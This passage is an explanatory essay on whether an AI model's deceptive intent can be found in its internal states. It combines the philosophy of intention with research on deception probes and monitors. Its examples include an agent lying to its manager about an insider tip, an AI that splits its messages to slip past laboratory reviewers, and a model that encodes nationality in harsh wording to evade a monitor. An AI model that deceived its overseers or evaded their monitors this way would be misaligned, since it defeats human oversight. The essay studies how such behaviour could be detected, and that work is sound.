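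Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that an audit may miss a harmful persona that is inactive at the time. Researchers can avoid guessing the trigger by running the probe in every conversation while the model is in use, so that it is running when the persona becomes active. Such a probe could have flagged the Bird Labs model the first time it lied to an enterprise customer about its goal, though by then the model might already have given that customer biased advice.

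## Could a model intend something that no internal state encodes?

A detector that runs in every conversation can catch a dormant goal when it becomes active, but only if something in the network then corresponds to the goal, which may not always be the case. Philosophers disagree about whether an intention is something inside the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention describes a "deep opposition" between accounts that treat intention as a mental state that explains action and accounts that do not.

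### Intentions and their surroundings

Wittgenstein wrote in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that an intention is embedded in its situation, including human customs and institutions. Nobody could intend to play chess if the game did not exist, whatever was going on in their head. Likewise, the trading agent could not intend to hide a tip from its manager in a world without companies or rules about tips. Wittgenstein also remarked that if God had looked into our minds, he could not have seen there whom we were speaking of.

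These remarks don't rule out detecting intentions inside a network. A banknote is money only because of banks and laws, but a machine can still detect one in someone's wallet. Similarly, an intention to deceive could be a state inside the network that counts as one only because of facts outside it. A researcher who found the state would need to know those facts to interpret it.

The agent's situation can also differ in ways that no reading of its internal state could detect. Suppose two copies of the trading agent receive the same text, one from a real manager and the other from an automated test. Their activations are identical, but only the copy writing to the manager can mislead anyone. Intentions plausibly depend on how the agent takes the world to be. If so, both copies intend the same thing, even though one cannot succeed, and a detector should give them the same score.

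Elizabeth Anscombe developed a related account in *Intention* (1957). McGinn argues in *Wittgenstein and Anscombe's Intention* that Wittgenstein was already working out most of its basic elements while Anscombe was his pupil. For Anscombe, an action is intentional if a certain kind of "Why?" question applies to it. If we ask a man why he is moving his arm up and down, the answer is that he is pumping water. If we keep asking why, we learn that he is pumping to refill a house's water supply, and refilling it to poison the people who live there. Each answer gives the purpose of the one before. The intention is this order in what the man does, and it requires no extra mental event alongside the pumping.

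Asking the trading agent why it denied the tip may not tell us what it intended. Anscombe's account was made for people, who can usually say what they are doing and why. The steering experiments on tool use showed that a model's written reasoning can justify a choice that something else caused, and an agent that lies about a tip may also lie about its reasons.

Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), imagines a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories, then asks where the university is. The visitor expects another building, but the university is the way those places are organised. Angelou and Smith, in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, use this passage to suggest that looking for the part of a network that is its deceptive intention might be the same kind of mistake.

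Ryle's example is a better argument against relying on a snapshot than against detection in general. A visitor who saw only one library could not tell that the town had a university, but could find out by studying how the colleges admit students and who awards the degrees.

### Plans and causes

Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) identifies intentions by what they do over time. Someone who decides on Monday to fly to Boston on Friday stops debating whether to go, looks for a flight and turns down a dinner on Friday evening. The intention settles one question, raises new ones about how to carry it out and rules out conflicting plans. In the trading agent's case, we could check whether it keeps its later statements consistent with the denial and takes further steps to hide the tip. A single snapshot might capture the state that has these effects, but only observations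 over time could show that it has them.

Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that reasons are causes. The trading agent might have a reason to mislead its manager, and might deny the tip, but not *for* that reason. It might just be repeating the standard reply to such questions. If the reason to mislead did not cause the denial, it is hard to say what would make it the agent's reason for denying the tip. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action, the dominant view is still that explanations by reasons are causal.

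If intentions are causes, something in the network must produce their effects. It need not be in one place, just as a crowd can make a bridge sway when no single walker could.

### Testing for intention by guaranteeing the outcome

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea of acting for a reason into a testable definition of intention. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good were that outcome guaranteed anyway. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway. Destroying the car is only a side effect, since he would still want the fire even if the car were sure to be destroyed without it.

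For a single outcome $o$, an action $a$ and an alternative $a'$, the condition is roughly

$$U(a) \le U(a' \text{ with } o \text{ guaranteed})$$

where $U$ is the value the agent expects. Suppose the trading agent values its manager's ignorance at 10 and lying at −1. Denying the tip is worth 9 and confessing is worth 0. If the manager were certain to remain ignorant whatever the agent wrote, confessing would be worth 10. That is at least 9, so the agent intends the manager's ignorance. The denial also makes the chat log one sentence longer, but a confession with a longer log is still worth 0, so the agent does not intend the longer log.

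The full definition allows for several reasons at once. For example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, but she would keep the money if she got only one of these benefits. Guaranteeing just one outcome might not change what she does, so researchers have to look for the smallest set of outcomes that would, though in practice they can't check every set.

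This definition depends on the agent's own picture of the world. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with an example. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but did not intend to kill him by running him over.

Since researchers can rarely inspect an AI system's picture of the world, Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test for intention: whether the system acts differently when the outcome is already guaranteed. They tried it on GPT-4 in a conversation where a user who might be having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 intended its first reply to get the user medical help.

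The test can give the wrong answer. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4." Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Another possibility is that naming it made avoiding harm matter more to GPT-4 than being helpful.

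They prove that the two versions agree if the system always chooses the best action after every change and switches to an alternative when the two are equally good. A real system may not meet either condition. An agent indifferent to lying might keep denying the tip even after the manager's ignorance was assured, and the test would then miss its intention.

The behavioural version does not refer to any location inside the system, so a huge lookup table could pass if it stored a suitable response to every situation, including those with the outcome fixed. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their test may ascribe intentions to a very broad range of systems, and consider it more appropriate the more a system resembles a rational agent. Passing the test therefore shows that behaviour depends on an outcome in the right way, but not that any internal variable encodes that outcome as a goal.

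### A chess program that gets its queen out early

In 1977, Daniel Dennett described how the designer of a chess program complained about a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because opponents could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet nothing in the rival program stated such a rule. Dennett took the example to show that we can correctly describe a system as having a belief or an aim that it doesn't represent anywhere.

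Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, describes several ways this could happen. In the least interesting one, a chess program follows a general rule to deploy its highest-rated piece under certain conditions. Early in a game that piece is the queen, so the program writes "deploy the queen" into its memory while running. The phrase isn't in the code, but a snapshot of the program's memory taken at the right moment would show it.

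The early queen could also result from the order in which the program considers moves. Suppose it starts with the least valuable pieces and moves on to more valuable ones only if no earlier move scores well enough. If the scoring rewards aggression, few opening moves will pass, and the program will soon reach the queen without having any goal concerning it. The trading agent could arrive at a denial in the same way, if training had made it reject any draft that admits breaking a rule and the first remaining draft was a denial.

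The pattern could also depend partly on how the program's opponents play. Suppose the program uses poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board, and strong opponents always respond in a way that leaves only the queen to defend its knights. Similarly, a model trained to answer briefly might regularly mislead managers who ask badly worded questions, without aiming to. Reading its activations could not reveal such an aim, and the misleading answers would stop if the managers asked better questions.

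Finally, the program could execute a rule about the queen without representing it. Cummins compares this to a rubber band, which stretches when pulled but does not contain a description of stretching. For a neural network, the closest equivalent is a tendency built into the weights. Activations might show that the tendency was triggered and what it led to, but they need not contain a statement of the rule.

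Cummins disagrees with Dennett about whether these cases count as belief. For Cummins, a belief requires a representation that the system can use as a premise in reasoning and revise in the light of evidence. The program has no such representation, so it does not believe that it should move its queen early. If intentions must meet a similar standard, a model can't intend something that it does not represent. But it could still mislead people regularly and predictably, which would matter to them whatever we call it.

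AlphaZero, a chess engine, is a more modern example. It combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a search through possible continuations. Lewis Smith, Angelou's co-author, discusses it in the essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). When the network's evaluation favours a move, researchers may be able to read that preference from its activations. But if the engine prefers move A to move B because A turned out better across a search 200 moves deep, it may not represent those reasons in any single place.

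The essay points out that the *decision* must still appear somewhere, since the engine has to output one of the moves. The same must be true of the trading agent just before it writes the denial. If the agent's intention were tacit, a detector could still find the denial, but could not tell from that alone whether the agent was aiming to mislead anyone.

### Simple, composite, redundant and tacit

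Angelou and Smith distinguish several ways an intention could relate to what the network computes. In the convenient case, *simple correspondence*, a single internal variable stands for the intention. Their example is the refusal direction, which researchers can measure instead of claiming that a model has decided to refuse.

An intention could also be *composite*, made of simpler states that each have a variable of their own. It could be *redundant*, with different mechanisms doing the same job depending on how someone phrases the question. Or it could be *tacit*, like a glider in the Game of Life, in Angelou and Smith's comparison. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules, and a glider is a real, predictable pattern that travels across the grid even though no rule describes it.

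| Relation | In the trading agent | What reading more of the network would add |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | One variable stands for the aim of misleading the manager | Little, once researchers have found the variable |
| Composite | Separate variables hold the facts about the tip, what the manager believes and what the agent wants | Often a lot, if the detector combines them correctly |
| Redundant | One mechanism handles direct questions and another handles written reports | Coverage of mechanisms that a narrow probe would miss |
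| Tacit | Each denial arises from particulars of the case, with no shared variable | Possibly nothing that carries over to a new case |

Angelou and Smith do not estimate how likely each relation is. The glider also supports a more hopeful conclusion than they draw from it. No single cell contains a glider, but anyone watching a patch of the grid for a few steps can easily recognise one. If deception were like that, the right detector would read many activations over time. A regularity is harder to detect when its instances share no internal pattern, like the discovered attacks of the chess program that searches.

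### Can harmless steps add up to deception?

An argument that has circulated among AI safety researchers since 2023 concludes that training a model not to think deceptive thoughts may fail even if the training appears to work. Its premises are roughly these:

1. Misleading the people in charge would sometimes help a system reach its goals. This is a fact about the system's circumstances, and training the system to avoid certain thoughts does not change it.
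2. A system capable of difficult work needs general methods, such as investigating obstacles, simplifying a problem and restating it in another form.
3. These methods are harmless in themselves, and training them away would make the system much less useful.
4. Any detector or training penalty recognises deceptive thoughts only in certain forms.
5. General methods can restate a problem in a form that the detector does not recognise.
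6. A system that searches widely for solutions will sometimes find one that works because it misleads people.

It follows that a system could come to deceive people through a combination of steps, none of which would set off the detector.

A deliberately fanciful story illustrates the argument. An AI sends instructions to a biology laboratory and notices that long messages cause long delays. The delays occur because people are reviewing the messages, but training has made the AI drop any line of thought about getting around a review. It treats the interruption as an ordinary fault and translates the problem into an abstract network of points and weighted connections, like those it uses for strategy games. It solves the problem in that form by sending about a dozen short requests first and the long one on a particular weekday. The message gets past the reviewers, although the AI never had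 a thought that its training would have blocked.

Earlier results support the premise that detectors recognise only certain forms, since some deception probes failed when the style of the text changed. The premise that useful methods can't be separated from harmful uses of them is less certain. Researchers could train the system to translate each finished plan back into plain terms and check whether it would mislead anyone. They could also try to make honesty one of its goals, so that it used the same general methods to find ways its plans might mislead people. Nobody knows how to do either reliably. The argument's first premise suggests a different remedy, which is to ensure that the system gains nothing from deception.

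Even if every premise is true, the intention in the story is still encoded in the model's internal state. The abstract network includes points that stand for the reviewers and weights for how carefully each one checks, so it contains the whole plan in an unfamiliar form. A detector given examples of that form might recognise the plan. The argument therefore mainly shows that a detector can be set up to find the wrong thing.

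It is also unclear whether the AI *intends* to deceive. It certainly intends to avoid the delay, because it would send the long message immediately if the laboratory were guaranteed to act promptly. But it may represent the reviewers only as a source of delay, without knowing that anyone will be misled. It would then resemble Louis, who did not know that the pedestrian was his uncle. A perfect detector of deceptive intent would correctly find none, even though the reviewers would still have missed the message.

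### What this does to tests of detectors

According to Smith and colleagues, a deception detector would keep working in new situations only if a model's deceptions had some internal mechanism in common, even if it were only a by-product. Their hardest case is a model that is an enormous table of stored responses. We might classify some of its answers as deceptive, but knowing where one lie was stored would not help us find the next. No such model could exist at a realistic scale, because storing every possible response of GPT-3 would take far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe.

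They expect simpler kinds of deception, such as reflexes, to have separate mechanisms from strategic deception, so they warn against testing a detector on a mixture of the two. A detector could identify strategic deception perfectly and still miss every reflex, and researchers who had labelled both as deceptive would wrongly conclude that the detector worked poorly.

One experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss shows how hard it can be to label a model's behaviour as intentional. Researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of the model, which made the decisions. The rewards favoured applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got the information past the monitor. It could have been planning to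 conceal something or have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely, because the training task was so narrow.

Ward and colleagues' test could help distinguish an intention from a habit here. Researchers could tell the summarising model that the second copy already has each applicant's nationality. If the model was writing critically to pass on that information, it would no longer need to, but if it was doing so out of habit, it would probably continue.

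Smith and colleagues doubt that today's language models contain anything like a chess program's tree search. When models carry out a complicated deception, they usually write out the plan in their reasoning, so these deceptions share an obvious feature. Smith and colleagues are less confident about models that reason in hidden vectors, which might work somewhat like a search. Lewis Smith is an author of all three of these critiques, so they are not three independent judgments.

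### Replies on behalf of detectors

The refusal direction shows that at least one state we describe in terms of decisions has a variable that researchers can read and change. It is weaker evidence that deception has such a variable. Developers train models to refuse many kinds of request in much the same way, so one internal switch is an efficient solution. Deceptions vary more, and developers try to prevent them.

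Researchers may also be able to read parts of an intention when they can't read the whole. Angelou and Smith suggest breaking strategic deception into abilities such as modelling the world, modelling oneself, modelling the user, pursuing long-term goals and hiding one's reasoning. Models use most of these abilities in harmless conversations too, so researchers could collect many examples without waiting for a model to scheme.

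Detecting all the components would not be enough to identify an intention to deceive, because an honest agent can have them too. An agent that decides to tell its manager about the tip also represents the tip, the manager's ignorance and its own goals. It differs from the deceptive agent in how these representations are connected, since it acts to inform the manager rather than to keep the manager ignorant. Researchers would have to find that connection as well, or infer it from what the agent does.

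Belief is perhaps the most promising component. If researchers could always tell when a model believed one thing and said another, they would catch strategic deceptions that rely on lying without finding the aim behind them. The belief that Paris is the capital of France may well have a simple internal counterpart. It is less clear whether the belief that a safeguard is adequate has one, since the model might have to work out an answer each time. A model could also say whatever its listener wants to hear without representing whether it is true, and then there would be no contrary belief to find.

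A detector does not have to be complete to be useful. Smith and colleagues accept that one with "any signal at all" could reduce risk, for instance by alerting people during safety tests. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* distinguishes finding examples of dangerous behaviour from guaranteeing that there is none. Tacit representation does not prevent researchers from finding examples that have readable variables. It does undermine a guarantee based on a catalogue of everything a network represents, because even a complete catalogue could omit a tacit aim.

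### How to tell a spread-out intention from a tacit one

If an intention is spread over several places, the network uses some combination of activations that represents it. Each part may be uninformative alone, as in the example of two bits that together determine a goal. If the intention is tacit, no such combination exists. We can tell the two apart by checking whether the same internal variable helps produce different deceptions. Predicting the odds of a deceptive reply doesn't distinguish them, because anyone with the full state can do that in either case by running the model.

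Angelou and Smith ask what evidence would suggest a tacit representation. An experiment could start with behaviour, to check that an intention exists. Researchers might tell the trading agent that its manager always assumes the opposite of what the agent says. An agent that aims to mislead should then confess, while one that denies tips out of habit would keep denying them. Researchers would need similar tests in very different settings, such as selling a car and reporting on a failed software test.

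They would then train detectors on all but one of the settings and test them on the remaining one. The detectors would read one activation, then a column, then the entire grid, with readouts flexible enough to combine the parts. Finally, they would use activation patching to copy whatever the best detector relied on from a deceptive run into an honest run in a different setting.

| Test | If the intention is spread out | If it is tacit |
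|---|---|---|
| A wider reading in a familiar setting | More accurate | Possibly more accurate |
| The same reading in an unfamiliar setting | Well above chance | Close to chance |
| More settings in the training data | Better results in unfamiliar ones | Little lasting improvement |
| Patching all the relevant places together | The model deceives in a way that suits the new setting | At most, particular words or steps carry over |

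The first test can't distinguish the two cases, because a wide detector can learn the quirks of one setting. Patching is the most informative test. If patching in activations from the insider-trading conversation made the model start concealing a fault in a car, that would be strong evidence that they encoded something like an aim to mislead. The patch would have to cover all the relevant places at once, as patching did for the attention heads that carry the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B.

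Interpreting negative results would require a comparison. Researchers could run the same tests on two small networks whose workings they already know, one with a goal deliberately spread over several layers and one whose behaviour arises from a search. If the tests could not distinguish the two networks, they would reveal little about a chatbot.

Researchers have already identified a modest example of a tacit preference in the Sokoban network, which prefers short routes. Taufeeque and colleagues could design a test to rule out that the network was comparing route lengths because they had worked out how it builds its routes. For a language model, researchers would need at least a rough idea of what produces its deceptions before they could construct a case where that mechanism would produce a different reply from an aim to mislead.
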